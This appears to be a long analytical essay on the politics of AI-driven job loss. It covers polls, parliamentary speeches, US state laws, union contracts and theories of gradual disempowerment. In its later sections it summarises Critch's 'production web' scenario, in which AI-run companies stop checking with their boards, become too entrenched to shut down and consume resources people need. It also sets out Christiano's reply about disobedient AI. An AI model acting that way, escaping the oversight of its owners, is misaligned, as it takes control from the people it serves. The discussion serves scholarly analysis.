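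Workers have soured on AI too. *Why office workers are turning against AI* (Merchant, 2026) describes an analysis of employees' reviews on the jobs site Glassdoor. Among reviews that mentioned AI, the share that were positive about it fell from 81% in 2019 to 43% in 2026. Only about a fifth of the complaints were about replacement, and many others were about having to use AI tools or about surveillance. Directors and other senior staff were among the most positive, so the people who decide whether to automate tend to like AI.

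Neither US party has become the clear choice for people with these worries. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. This leaves an opening for a politician who wants to take up the issue, but a voter who is angry about automation may not know whom to vote for.

### Workers who blame someone else

Earlier automation changed how people voted, but it rarely led them to vote against automation itself. In a 2021 study of western Europe, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig found that people whose jobs were more vulnerable to industrial robots were more likely to support the radical right. Those parties campaigned on immigration and national decline and said little about robots. The political scientist Nicole Wu similarly found, in a survey from the 2016 US election, that workers at higher risk of automation were more likely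 to oppose free trade agreements and to want less immigration. This fits the finding that layoffs anger people more when the jobs go abroad.

Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, looked for a similar effect from AI using a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in the United States, Britain, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. Google DeepMind, an AI company where Jacobs works, supported the survey. Jacobs sorted workers into four groups by what they valued most in a job: pay, purpose, the company of others, or status. Fear of replacement by AI was not significantly linked to plans to vote for a right-wing or populist party in any of the groups.

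People who thought AI would probably replace them tended to view its effect on politics more favourably. Many of them expected AI to be good for work in their industry, even if it took their own job. Workers who expected AI to harm jobs across their industry were much more negative, and in Britain they were also more likely to think the system was rigged.

A survey taken at one moment can't show cause and effect. This one also came early, when few of these workers had lost a job to AI, whereas the robot research covered years of actual change in factories. Still, Jacobs's results suggest that private fear is a poor basis for a movement. Workers may need to see AI as a threat to their whole trade.

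One worker in five would refuse to give up their job even for a guaranteed income of 120% of their salary, so even a movement that won very generous compensation would leave some people aggrieved. Among those who did name a price, workers who felt more threatened by AI asked for less. Jacobs can't tell whether the fear lowered their price, but if it did, the workers with the most to lose would also accept the least compensation.

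### What politicians propose

In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) examined how political parties respond. They collected 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026, and used an AI model to find and classify the ones about AI and work. The model agreed with a human coder on whether a speech was relevant in 97.8% of 538 test cases.

Politicians talk about AI and work more than they used to. Speeches on AI and related technologies rose from 1.06% of all speeches in 2023 to 1.70% in early 2026, and the share of those that dealt with work rose from 18% to 34%. Even so, only about one speech in 175 dealt with both subjects in early 2026.

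When speakers proposed a response, they mostly wanted more AI. Investment and help with adoption made up 55.2% of the responses, regulation and restriction 21.8%, training 20.6%, and compensation for workers 2.3%. The regulation figure overstates support for rules against job loss, because the largest topic within it was copyright and the protection of creative industries. By a rougher sorting of topics, safeguards against job loss made up 27.2% of the regulation category, or about 6% of all responses.

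Radical left parties were the only group that mainly wanted to restrict AI. Social democrats, historically the parties of organised labour, leaned towards adoption. So did the radical right, which described AI as an opportunity about as often as mainstream conservatives did. The parties that gained votes from workers exposed to robots have therefore not offered protection from AI so far.

Parties in government were also somewhat keener on AI than parties in opposition. Ministers have to answer for growth and for how the country compares with its rivals, so an opposition party that wins votes by attacking automation may find restraint less attractive once it governs. However, the study does not show that taking office changes a party's views.

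The speeches end in April 2026, before the US midterms, and they don't show what became law. Chueri and Törnberg expect that visible job losses could strengthen demands for compensation or sharpen the left's opposition. Still, for most of the period in which AI became a mass product, legislators mainly discussed how to get more of it.

### The rules so far

Legislators who want to act on jobs have mostly begun by requiring companies to disclose information. Three US states now make companies disclose AI's role in layoffs, according to Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026). California's version, signed on 30 September 2026, applies when AI wholly or substantially causes a mass layoff by replacing or automating jobs, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

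New York's weak disclosure rule has achieved little. The state added a question about automation to its layoff form in 2025, and no employer cited AI as a reason for layoffs in the first year. The National Law Review suggests that employers may not know whether they have to answer, because the state never changed the underlying law. Yet by the count Giella reports, employers across the country cited AI in 54,694 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2025 and 142,393 in the same months of 2026. About 21,000 of those came in November, after three quiet months.

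A stronger New York bill would make larger employers report every year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices. Both houses passed it in June 2026 (The Post-Journal, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*, 2026), but its sponsors were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it in August (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026). Such reports don't directly restrain anyone, but they could still matter because people who don't know they lost their jobs to automation can blame trade or immigrants instead.

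Other measures guarantee access to a human. A Spanish law of December 2025 requires large companies and providers of basic services to let callers reach a person, and gives them a year to comply. Two US senators, one from each party, proposed a similar right in 2025, with the added condition that the person be in the United States.

Some rules would reserve whole tasks for people. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could imagine self-driving trucks running up and down his motorway day and night. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained person in heavy driverless trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. Professionals have had more success. Illinois banned AI from providing therapy in 2025, and Newsom's 2026 package included limits on AI in patient care, according to CalMatters' *On AI, Newsom gives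 labor only some of what it demanded* (2026). Doctors and therapists can argue that such rules protect patients, while truck drivers have to persuade people that driverless trucks are dangerous.

California also passed the No Robo Bosses Act, which bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. Maxwell (2026), in *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, calls it the first law of its kind in the country. The EU has a comparable rule for people who work through apps, such as delivery riders, which member states had until 2 December 2026 to adopt. Both rules concern who makes the decision, so a human director at the phone company could still dismiss all 2,000 agents because AI is cheaper.

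Arbitrators in China have gone further. In a case that Beijing's labour authorities published in December 2025, a company had switched to AI and dismissed a man who collected map data. The arbitrators ruled that adopting AI was the company's own choice, so it was not the kind of unforeseeable change that lets an employer end a contract. The employer should first try retraining the worker or offering him another post. This is one of the clearest limits on replacing workers anywhere, but it comes from a state that promotes AI heavily and does not hold competitive elections, so it tells us little about the power of voters.

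Taxes on automation have made the least progress. MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks* reports that bills in New York and Mississippi did not advance in 2026. South Korea's so-called robot tax, announced in 2017, only reduced a tax break for companies that invested in automation. New Jersey is instead considering a tax credit of up to $750,000 for employers that adopt AI and keep their headcount.

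The table shows whether the main American measures, or a right like Spain's to reach a person, would have changed the phone company's decision on the closure. The company saves $60 million a year, which is $30,000 for each agent it lays off, and each agent costs about $40,000 a year.

| Measure | Cost to the phone company |
|---|---|
| Naming AI in the layoff notice (California, law) | Almost nothing |
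| Fine for failing to give 90 days' notice (New Jersey, bill) | Up to $6 million, once |
| Wages for a 90-day transition (Minnesota, bill) | About $20 million, once |
| Tax of up to $10,000 per lost job (Mississippi, failed bill) | Up to $20 million, once |
| Losing the credit for keeping staff (New Jersey, bill) | Up to $750,000 |
| A right to reach a person, if it takes 200 agents | About $6 million a year |

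If the company had to pay all of these, it would recover the one-off costs within the first year. A tax would have to be about $30,000 per job every year to make the closure unprofitable. The measures that legislators can pass cost employers little, which is probably part of the reason they can pass them.

The unions that sponsored California's laws do not see them as trivial. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) declared victory when Newsom signed, and Xinhua reports that the state's Chamber of Commerce had opposed the disclosure and dismissal bills over compliance costs and penalties. The press had trouble judging how much labour had won. CalMatters first reported that Newsom had given labour "only some" of what it demanded, then changed the headline to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026).

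### Safety laws and jobs

The best-known AI laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, are mainly meant to prevent catastrophes, such as an AI system helping someone build a weapon or escaping its developer's control. They require the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither law would prevent a reliable AI system from taking over the work of every call centre in California.

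In the AP-NORC poll, about as many people wanted the government to keep AI under human control as wanted it to protect workers. A politician can therefore respond to public worry about AI with a safety law that does not limit automation. Safety laws are easier to pass partly because they apply to a few developers, while limits on replacing workers would affect nearly every large employer.

### What unions have won

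Unions can win concessions on automation without the support of a majority of voters. In 1960, US West Coast dockworkers accepted labour-saving machinery in return for about $29 million over five and a half years, which paid for early retirement and guaranteed incomes. Employers also promised not to lay off fully registered dockworkers because of the machines, but made no such promise to men with a lower grade of registration. Harry Bridges, the union's leader, believed mechanisation was coming anyway and wanted the union to be paid for it while it could still obstruct the change.

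Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts took a harder line. About 45,000 struck for three days in October 2024, and in February 2025 they ratified a contract that raises pay by 62% over six years, bars fully automated terminals, and makes employers add jobs when they bring in certain semi-automated machines. Donald Trump, then president-elect, had sided with the union. The first agreement compensated workers, whereas this one is as close as any union has come to halting automation, though it runs only until 2030.

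Hollywood's unions won partial limits on AI. Writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and actors for 118. The writers' contract barred studios from giving AI a writing credit or forcing writers to use it. Actors won the right to consent to digital copies of themselves and to be paid for them. Both contracts ran out in mid-2026, so within three years the unions had to negotiate the same issues again, with studios that had much better AI.

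All these victories depended on strikes being expensive. A closed port holds up cargo for a whole region, and in 2023 studios could not make films without writers or actors. The phone company's agents had similar power before the AI system worked, because a walkout would have left ten million customers with nobody to call. Once the system can answer those calls, the agents lose that power, because a strike only saves the company their wages.

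The best time for the agents to bargain is before the company can do without them. They could copy Bridges and ask for a third of the saving, which is $20 million a year, or $10,000 each. As with the machines that Hobsbawm studied, the difficulty is that workers have to organise while the threat still looks distant.

After that point, some leverage remains:

- Colleagues whom AI can't yet replace could strike on the agents' behalf. The technicians who repair the phone network are an obvious example.
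- An actor can refuse permission for a digital copy, although a wholly invented performer needs nobody's consent.
- A contract signed earlier still binds the employer until it expires.
- Former workers can still vote and campaign.

Most office workers have little leverage. Their leverage also shrinks as AI becomes able to do more of their work. Only about 6% of private-sector employees in the United States belong to a union, and US law largely forbids workers at one company from striking to put pressure on another.

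### Money and federal power

The AI industry has spent heavily to keep regulation light. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) describes Leading the Future, a political fund that began with $140 million to support candidates who favour AI. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz reportedly gave $50 million each. Employees of the big AI companies have organised a rival group, the Guardrails Alliance, which collects small donations and has far less money.

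The industry's spending did not bring it good election results, as the data-centre votes and the races in Ohio and Texas showed. But elections draw public attention, which helps popular causes. Lobbyists may do better with the less visible decisions that follow.

Less than three weeks after the vote, New York Governor Hochul vetoed a bill that would have made AI services warn users that their answers might be wrong (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). The legislature had passed it almost unanimously, but trade groups representing OpenAI, Meta and others lobbied against it. Hochul said the bill was too broad and might violate free-speech protections, which is a serious legal objection, so the lobbying may not have decided the matter. Still, the bill failed despite near-unanimous support in the legislature, even though a warning label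 would cost an AI company far less than a limit on replacing workers would cost employers.

The industry's allies have also tried to stop states from regulating AI at all. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI rules, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. California still passed its workplace laws. The day before Newsom signed them, according to Maxwell, Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and announced a "morally binding" agreement on safety.

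A federal override would hurt workers more than most groups, because nearly all US rules on AI and jobs come from the states. But the Senate vote shows that a plain ban on state laws can be very unpopular with politicians of both parties.

### Whose preferences become policy?

In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared public opinion on 1,779 proposed changes in US policy with what the government later did. The preferences of affluent Americans and of organised interest groups, especially business, helped predict the outcome. Once they took those into account, the average citizen's preferences made almost no difference. If this is right, a poll in which most people want to slow AI is little help in predicting whether the government will.

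Critics object that middle-income and rich Americans seldom disagree. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) reanalyzed the same data and found that the two groups wanted the same thing on about nine questions in ten. When they differed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. Ordinary people may therefore get what they want fairly often, though mainly when richer people want it too.

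The critics' finding is less reassuring about automation than about most issues, because it compares the rich with the middle class and leaves out organised business, which has an unusually direct interest in being free to replace workers. If affluent professionals came to fear for their own jobs, they could change the outcome by siding with other workers, since politicians are said to listen to them.

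Gilens and Page also found that policy is hard to change, whoever wants the change. Even when 80% of the public favoured a new policy, the government adopted it only about 43% of the time. About 80% of Americans want the government to protect workers from AI, though that is a broad aim and the study dealt with specific proposals. This bias towards inaction helps employers, because firms can already replace workers with AI and opponents would need new rules to restrain them.

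### Could unrest win a worldwide ban?

In *Automation and its Discontents* (2025), the philosophers Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred think that job losses could produce a much bigger response than a disclosure law. They start from the worry that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, and that only a lasting international ban on developing it might prevent this. Other philosophers had suggested using AI accidents to win support for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that small accidents look fixable, a large one could come too late, and there may be no warning at all.

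They propose using unemployment instead. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. AI replaces workers quickly and in many countries.
2. The workers blame AI and organise, with unions and threatened small businesses among their allies.
3. Labour movements coordinate across borders and demand that governments freeze AI research.
4. Governments agree to a ban and enforce it.

The plan depends on AI replacing people quickly. If it happened slowly, some would find new work, governments could calm the rest with small concessions, and many would blame themselves for failing to learn new skills. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that people who want a ban might, for now, support faster automation and oppose policies that soften it, such as labour protections and a basic income. On this view, nearly every measure that unions have won so far would weaken the case for a ban.

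They accept that the strategy is ethically dubious, since it allows workers to suffer for an uncertain benefit, and that mass unemployment could bring authoritarians to power. One objection is that dangerous AI might arrive before the job losses do. They answer that widespread automation should come first, because investors will pay for more advanced systems only if earlier ones make money. That is plausible, but investors can also pay for years in the hope of later profits.

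The third premise is the weakest. Even if jobs disappeared quickly, they would not disappear everywhere at the same time, and a government whose workers were still employed would see a chance to get ahead. Ortutay and Sanders report that Trump already resists slowing AI because of competition with China. The Great Depression quickly put people out of work in many countries at once, and governments responded by raising tariffs against one another. Research on robots also counts against the premise, since workers who lost out often turned against foreigners, the people this plan needs them to cooperate with.

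A ban on research would also leave existing systems in use, unless governments restricted those too. Like a shortage of computing power, it would therefore come too late for the phone company's agents.

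## Would people keep their power if firms and states no longer needed their work?

A strike hurts the phone company only while it needs its agents. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and five co-authors, similarly argues that firms and governments treat people fairly well partly because they need workers, buyers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI ended that need, strikes, boycotts and even votes would lose much of their force at about the same time, however angry people were.

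### Why institutions look after people

The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states currently give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because none of these systems can run without human work and thought.
3. As AI takes over the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
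4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of influence over one leads to losses elsewhere.
6. If the losses go far enough, people can no longer command resources or change outcomes, and may struggle even to stay alive.

The argument depends mostly on the second step, which is easy to overlook because no society has ever run without human work. A woman who buys coffee at a café has money mainly because an employer needs her work. She can boycott the café by spending her wage elsewhere, and she can pressure her employer by striking. If the employer replaces her with AI, she loses both kinds of leverage.

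Governments also depend on people. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive largely because they relied on their citizens for labour, taxes and military service. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse an order to shoot. With armed drones and automated surveillance, he would depend less on their consent.

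A state could stop depending on its workers for money. Suppose the phone company's government taxes wages and profits at 25%. The 2,000 agents together earn $80 million a year, so the government collects $20 million. After the closure, if the agents find no other work, it collects $15 million on the company's extra profit and up to $5 million from the AI supplier, so it loses little or nothing. But it now depends on two companies instead of 2,000 people for that revenue, and either company can threaten to move abroad.

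*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a mild outcome in which people live well on dividends or public payments while AI systems make more and more of the decisions. In its severe outcome, people have to compete with AI for land, energy and raw materials, and can no longer afford necessities even though the economy is booming. People still have incomes in the mild outcome, so it is not an automated corporate dystopia, but they would be poorly placed to stop it from turning into the severe one.

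New jobs, the usual economic answer to fears about automation, may relieve poverty without restoring people's political power. The blog post *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* argues that a group has political power only if it can coordinate and can also threaten either violence or the withdrawal of vital work. If all 2,000 agents retrained as fitness instructors, they would have wages again, but a nationwide strike by fitness instructors would not cut off the electricity or empty the shops.

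Rich countries have moved most of their workers into services without becoming dictatorships, which the post itself raises as an objection to its theory. It replies that office workers benefit from the leverage of lorry drivers and dockers, who can still bring a country like France to a halt. That is plausible, but it means democracy could look healthy until AI replaced the last vital workers, and the post concedes that this makes the theory hard to disprove.

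### How losses in one area spread to others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between economies, cultures and states can spread harm as easily as they prevent it. Governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments, but tobacco companies used their profits for decades to influence both lawmakers and public attitudes to smoking. An AI company could do the same with much more money, and each law it blocked would leave it with more profit to spend on blocking the next.

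The tobacco case also partly supports the optimistic view, because governments eventually restricted smoking. But those governments had a financial reason to keep people healthy, since sick workers pay less tax. They would have less reason to protect people whose work they no longer needed.

Culture affects whether people push back, because they have to notice a harm and agree on who caused it before they can act together. Until now, ideas have spread only through people, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. That limit would weaken if AI systems wrote and passed on much of what people read. People who relied on AI for friendship or advice might also oppose restrictions on it.

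A remedy in one area can weaken people in another. Suppose the government taxes the phone company and pays the former agents a basic income. This protects them from poverty, but they now depend for their living on a state that no longer needs revenue from them. If it later cuts the payments, they have no work to withhold in protest.

Duvenaud adds that a basic income could set recipients against each other. When people earn their own living, one person's success usually doesn't leave others worse off. When everyone lives on a fixed public budget, a bigger payment for one group means a smaller payment for another, and Duvenaud compares the recipients to baby birds cheeping for the same food. He accepts that they might instead campaign together for a bigger budget, which today's pensioners do fairly well.

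He also thinks mass unemployment could make governments less tolerant of protest. A country can put up with road blockades while most people have jobs to go to. If 30 or 40% of adults had time to protest every day, the state might collapse or restrict their freedoms. People could then lose their rights because they protested too effectively, whereas many pessimists expect them to be apathetic.

These mechanisms are all plausible, but *Gradual Disempowerment* does not estimate how strong any of them is. Some evidence exists for one, the link between taxes and political rights, because several countries already get much of their income from something other than their citizens' work.

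### What oil states suggest

Economists call a country a rentier state if its government lives mainly on income from a natural resource instead of taxes on its people. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that AI could put every government in this position. Good schools, fair courts and reliable roads make workers more productive, so a government gains much more from them if it lives on taxes from workers than if it lives on income from oil or AI.

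This also affects the jobs that people expect to survive automation. Most parents would want a human teacher for their children, but *The Intelligence Curse* points out that somebody has to fund the school. The essay suggests treating a rise in company taxes' share of government revenue as a warning sign. In 2022 that share was 11.5% in the average member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If company taxes rose towards those levels elsewhere, governments would depend less on their citizens' work.

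Oil states have treated their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Each country had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers pay for welfare when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would protect people from a ruler with AI surveillance and armed drones.

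Norway did better than either country. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per citizen. But Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already quite democratic did not.

The general claim that oil harms democracy is weaker than Drago and Laine suggest. It became a major research topic after Michael Ross studied 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil were less democratic. Smith and Waldner review this research in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* and find that many early studies used poor measures. They argue that any political curse is mostly limited to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Mexico and Indonesia became democracies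 while producing a lot of oil, and oil money arguably helped sustain Venezuela's democracy for decades.

Established democracies may not be completely immune, though. Smith and Waldner describe a study of US states going back to the late 1920s, which found that states with more oil and coal income had lower taxes and less competitive elections for governor. Less competitive elections are a much milder problem than dictatorship, but they arose in a rich democracy where private companies owned the oil.

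The record of oil states suggests that losing the need to tax workers does not end democracy by itself. That is fairly reassuring for the countries that lead in AI, since the United States is much more like Norway than Equatorial Guinea. But oil states still need human soldiers, officials and engineers, so we can't learn from their history what would happen if a government no longer needed any of them. AI income also would not run out as oil does.

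### Could an economy run without human customers?

A fully automated economy might not need people to buy its products. In *Ascended Economy?*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines two companies that sell to each other. One makes mining robots out of steel, and the other uses mining robots to produce steel. Both could keep growing even if no human wanted any more steel or robots.

Alexander doubts that companies would come to trade only with each other, serving no human want, on a large scale. The first companies have to sell to people, the next ones sell to those companies, and so on, so the whole chain should still depend on what people want. People should also still own the companies, because even if one company owns another, somebody has to own the first. A rich person could pay for steel and robot companies that supply only each other, but would have no reason to.

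Alexander can still imagine human wants getting lost by accident in a very long chain of companies. If each company does 99% of what the one before it wants, about 37% (0.99^100) of the original purpose is left after 100 companies. But he says of the whole scenario, "I don't think the future will be like this," because he expects an AI far more capable than people to emerge from a laboratory before such an economy has time to form. He thinks slower progress could lead to something like it, though.

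The AI researcher Andrew Critch takes the idea more seriously. In his story of a "production web", companies hand more and more decisions to AI because it negotiates and trades faster. The most automated companies prefer to deal with each other, since human managers slow them down. Eventually the companies that supply materials, buildings, power and machines can meet all of one another's needs. Their boards can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or only keeping them quiet. By the time the answer is clear, the companies are too well defended and too closely tied to basic needs for anyone to shut them down. They gradually use up the farmland, water and air that people need to live.

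Nobody in the story wants this outcome. Each board would like its AI chief executive to check decisions with the board, but checking takes time, and a company that does it loses business to rivals that don't. The boards might all prefer to slow down together, but they fail to reach an agreement, which competition law may hinder. Critch put the chance of human extinction through such a race at 10% or more this century, and by 2024 had put the chance of a similar outcome at 50%, as *Gradual Disempowerment* reports.

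Another AI researcher, Paul Christiano, replied that the story leaves out why the owners lose. A company that does what its shareholders want can automate everything, trade at full speed and still send them the profits. If it stops paying them, or uses up the air they breathe, its AI has stopped doing what they want. Christiano regards that as a failure to build obedient AI and doubts that competition alone would cause it. In the same discussion, Carl Shulman added that a few powerful governments could force companies to slow down, and that they already regulate companies for much less serious reasons than human extinction.

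Christiano's reply is convincing about owners. Competition can push firms into choices that reduce all their profits, as the demand externality does, but it does not by itself take the firms away from their shareholders. Critch has a stronger case that control might be imperfect, because small failures add up when companies make millions of decisions without asking anyone. How much they add up depends on how reliable AI becomes, and economic theory cannot settle that.

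### What happens to people who own little?

Critch also worried that companies and people who care only about growth would outcompete everyone else, because they reinvest everything and spend nothing on living well. Christiano answered that this would happen very slowly. He estimated that if most of the economy saves 99% of its income and he saves 95%, his share would fall by only about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold.

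The loss is even smaller if wealth grows in proportion to the share of income that people save. Christiano's wealth would then grow at 95/99 of the economy's rate, so the part of his original share that he kept would be

10,000^(95/99 − 1) ≈ 0.69.

He would keep about 69% of his original share. Since the economy would be 10,000 times as large, he would be about 6,900 times as rich. The table applies the same formula to people who save less, assuming that they live entirely on what they own, earn the same return as everyone else and pay no tax.

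| Share of income saved | Part of original share kept | Growth in wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100% | 10,000-fold |
| 95% | 69% | 6,900-fold |
| 50% | 1% | 105-fold |
| 25% | 0.1% | 10-fold |
| Nothing | 0.01% | None |

Christiano puts the world's current saving rate at about 25% of income. Someone who kept saving at that rate would become ten times as rich but would lose 99.9% of their share of the economy. They might live comfortably but have very little influence, much like people in the mild outcome in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

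Few people could save 95% of their income. Someone who needs $20,000 a year to live would need an income of $400,000 to do so. At a 5% return, earning that from savings takes $8 million. Returns might be much higher in a fast-growing economy, but a call-centre agent with no wage and $10,000 in savings would run out of money long before the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

Ownership is already very unequal. *The richest 20% are the only ones powering the U.S. economy* (Pringle, 2026) reports that the top fifth of Americans by income hold almost 90% of company shares and mutual funds. The average household in this group therefore holds roughly 30 times as much of this wealth as the average household outside it. If wages lost their value, obedient AI would keep the top fifth in control and leave most other people with very little. Christiano's reply therefore gives a reason to think companies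 are less likely to escape human control, but it does not rule out a corporate dystopia with human owners.

### How much do firms still depend on ordinary buyers?

If the rich already did nearly all the spending, companies could ignore everyone else even before AI replaced their work. The Moody's estimate of the top tenth's share of consumer spending seems to suggest that the country is partway there, but official figures are much lower:

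| Source | Top 10% of earners | Top 20% of earners |
|---|---|---|
| Moody's | 45.8% (2025) | About 60% (year to early 2026) |
| Dallas Fed researchers | – | 56.5% (average for the 2020s) |
| Prototype government series | 25.7% (2023) | – |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics survey | 22.9% (2024) | 38.3% (average for the 2020s) |

The sources differ partly because Moody's estimates spending indirectly. It uses wealth data to estimate how much each income group saves, then counts the rest of the group's after-tax income as spending. According to Advisor Perspectives, the economist Antoine Levy objects that the top tenth receives only 30 to 37% of income after taxes and benefits. Since rich people save a larger share of their income than others, their share of spending should be even lower.

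The government survey has the opposite problem, because the richest households are the most reluctant to answer questions about their money and people forget a lot of what they buy. Horwich (2026), in *Have U.S. consumers gone “K-shaped”?*, notes that the survey now captures less than 60% of the consumer spending in the national accounts, though some of the gap exists because the two count different things. The true figure for the top tenth is probably between the two estimates.

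Mark Zandi, the Moody's economist who produces the higher estimate, says he is more confident that the share has risen than about its level. But other estimates show little or no increase. The Dallas Fed researchers used a version of Zandi's method and found that the top fifth already did 53% of spending in the 1990s, so its share has risen by only a few points. In the prototype government series, the top tenth's share fell slightly, from 26.3% in 2000 to 25.7% in 2023.

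The latest figures differ on whether the spending gap between rich and poor is widening. Pringle reports Zandi's finding that the top fifth's spending rose 4% after inflation in the year to early 2026, while everyone else's did not grow. Liebergen (2026), in *The spending gap between wealthy and lower-income Americans may be narrowing*, reported in August that newer data suggested a smaller gap, though poorer households may have been keeping up by borrowing. Rich people's spending also depends heavily on stock prices, so a fall in the market could reduce their share of total spending without giving anyone else more power.

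The bottom 80% account for about 40% of consumer spending by the Moody's estimate and more than 60% by the government survey. Few companies that sell to the public could give up that much revenue. The figures are worth watching, but they do not show that American firms have stopped needing ordinary buyers.

### Do votes depend on wages?

Retired people have no jobs to withhold, but their votes count as much as workers' votes, and *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* calls the mostly retired baby boomers the most powerful group in every Western country. This is the best everyday evidence that people can keep political power after they stop working. The post suggests that retirees keep their power because the people with jobs and weapons want stability. Workers also expect to retire, and they have parents who rely on a pension. The owners of an automated economy would not expect to become unemployed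 themselves, so they would have less reason to protect people who had lost their jobs.

Still, falling wages would not automatically take away voters' power. Somebody would have to ignore election results, abolish elections or make them meaningless. Duvenaud expects elections to become meaningless. He thinks every politician will promise to protect jobs, but competition with other countries will leave them no practical way to do it, so voters will keep choosing a policy they never get. The weak job-protection laws passed so far are some evidence for his view, though the data-centre votes show that the public can still bind officials on simple, local decisions.

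Voters could also change who owns the economy instead of trying to save particular jobs. Alexander suggests giving every citizen a few shares in the automated companies, and Norway's oil fund shows that a state can hold a very large fortune for its people. In an economy 10,000 times the size of today's, a 1% tax would raise 100 times what the world now produces. Land would still be scarce, so this money would not buy everyone a house by the sea, but it could easily pay for food and medicine.

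Making up workers' lost pay would be hardest to afford when automation first began to replace them in large numbers. Workers receive about 60% of US national income, so if AI replaced all of them before the economy had grown, making up their pay would take about that share. If the economy had already grown tenfold, it would take about 6%.

Drago and Laine worry that a country with a generous basic income would fall behind its rivals. Christiano's calculation suggests that this disadvantage would be small once the economy was very large, because a country that saved 95% of its income would lose ground only slowly to one that saved 99%. The disadvantage would be much larger in the early years, when the payments took a big share of national income. An agreement between countries would help most in those years, but each country would also have the most to gain then by staying out.

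Ownership might not be enough to keep people in control. Duvenaud points to the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the wealth that followed. Their example shows the danger of holding the wrong assets, but a landowner who had bought shares in mills and railways could have done very well, and a public fund can invest in the whole economy. Duvenaud's deeper concern is that a small group who neither understand nor run a vast machine economy may not keep their property forever, though he admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for how they would lose it.

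### Would people wait for this to happen?

People can read these forecasts and act on them. Jedlička compares the situation to a bank run, in which customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause the failure. People who expect AI to make them powerless may likewise revolt, strike or change governments well before it can do so. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity" because the expectation of very powerful AI would cause it, whether or not the AI had arrived.

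*Gradual Disempowerment* says little about revolt and assumes that AI-run security forces could eventually contain one. That may be true once machines do the policing, but until then the police and soldiers would still be people, many with relatives who had lost their jobs. Jedlička is right that the paper moves too quickly from a society that needs its people to one that can safely ignore them.

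But the people who live off AI could defeat a revolt by those it has displaced. AI may also divide people in their private lives, because some will become attached to AI companions while others resent them. Jedlička's critique gives reason to think a quiet, steady loss of power is less likely, but no strong reason to think the alternative would be better for most people.

The outcome may also vary by region. Jedlička thinks the European Union's stronger employment rights and social security may help it absorb job losses with less conflict. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by contrast, forecasts that the loss of power will be global and permanent. If a region automated most of its work and, 20 years later, still had high household incomes and elections that changed policy, that would be good evidence against this forecast.

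## Would the response come before the harm is severe?

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem now known as Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is new, a government can change it cheaply but has little idea what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

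A regulator could have kept the phone company's call centre open with a single order before it closed, but could not have known then whether the agents would find other work or whether callers would come to prefer the AI. Five years later the regulator would know both, but by then the call centre would be gone.

Job losses are a milder case of the dilemma than a chemical that causes cancer 30 years later, because people notice at once when they lose a job. It can still take years to find out whether AI was the cause and whether the losses will last.

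### How automation becomes hard to reverse

Lock-in often starts with lost skills, as when the phone company loses touch with its trained agents. An occupation can lose its skills too if firms stop hiring beginners. The Chinese business site Huxiu points out that AI is taking over searches, first drafts and simple spreadsheets, the low-risk tasks on which beginners learn judgement. Firms that want experienced people in 2036 will depend on some firm hiring beginners now.

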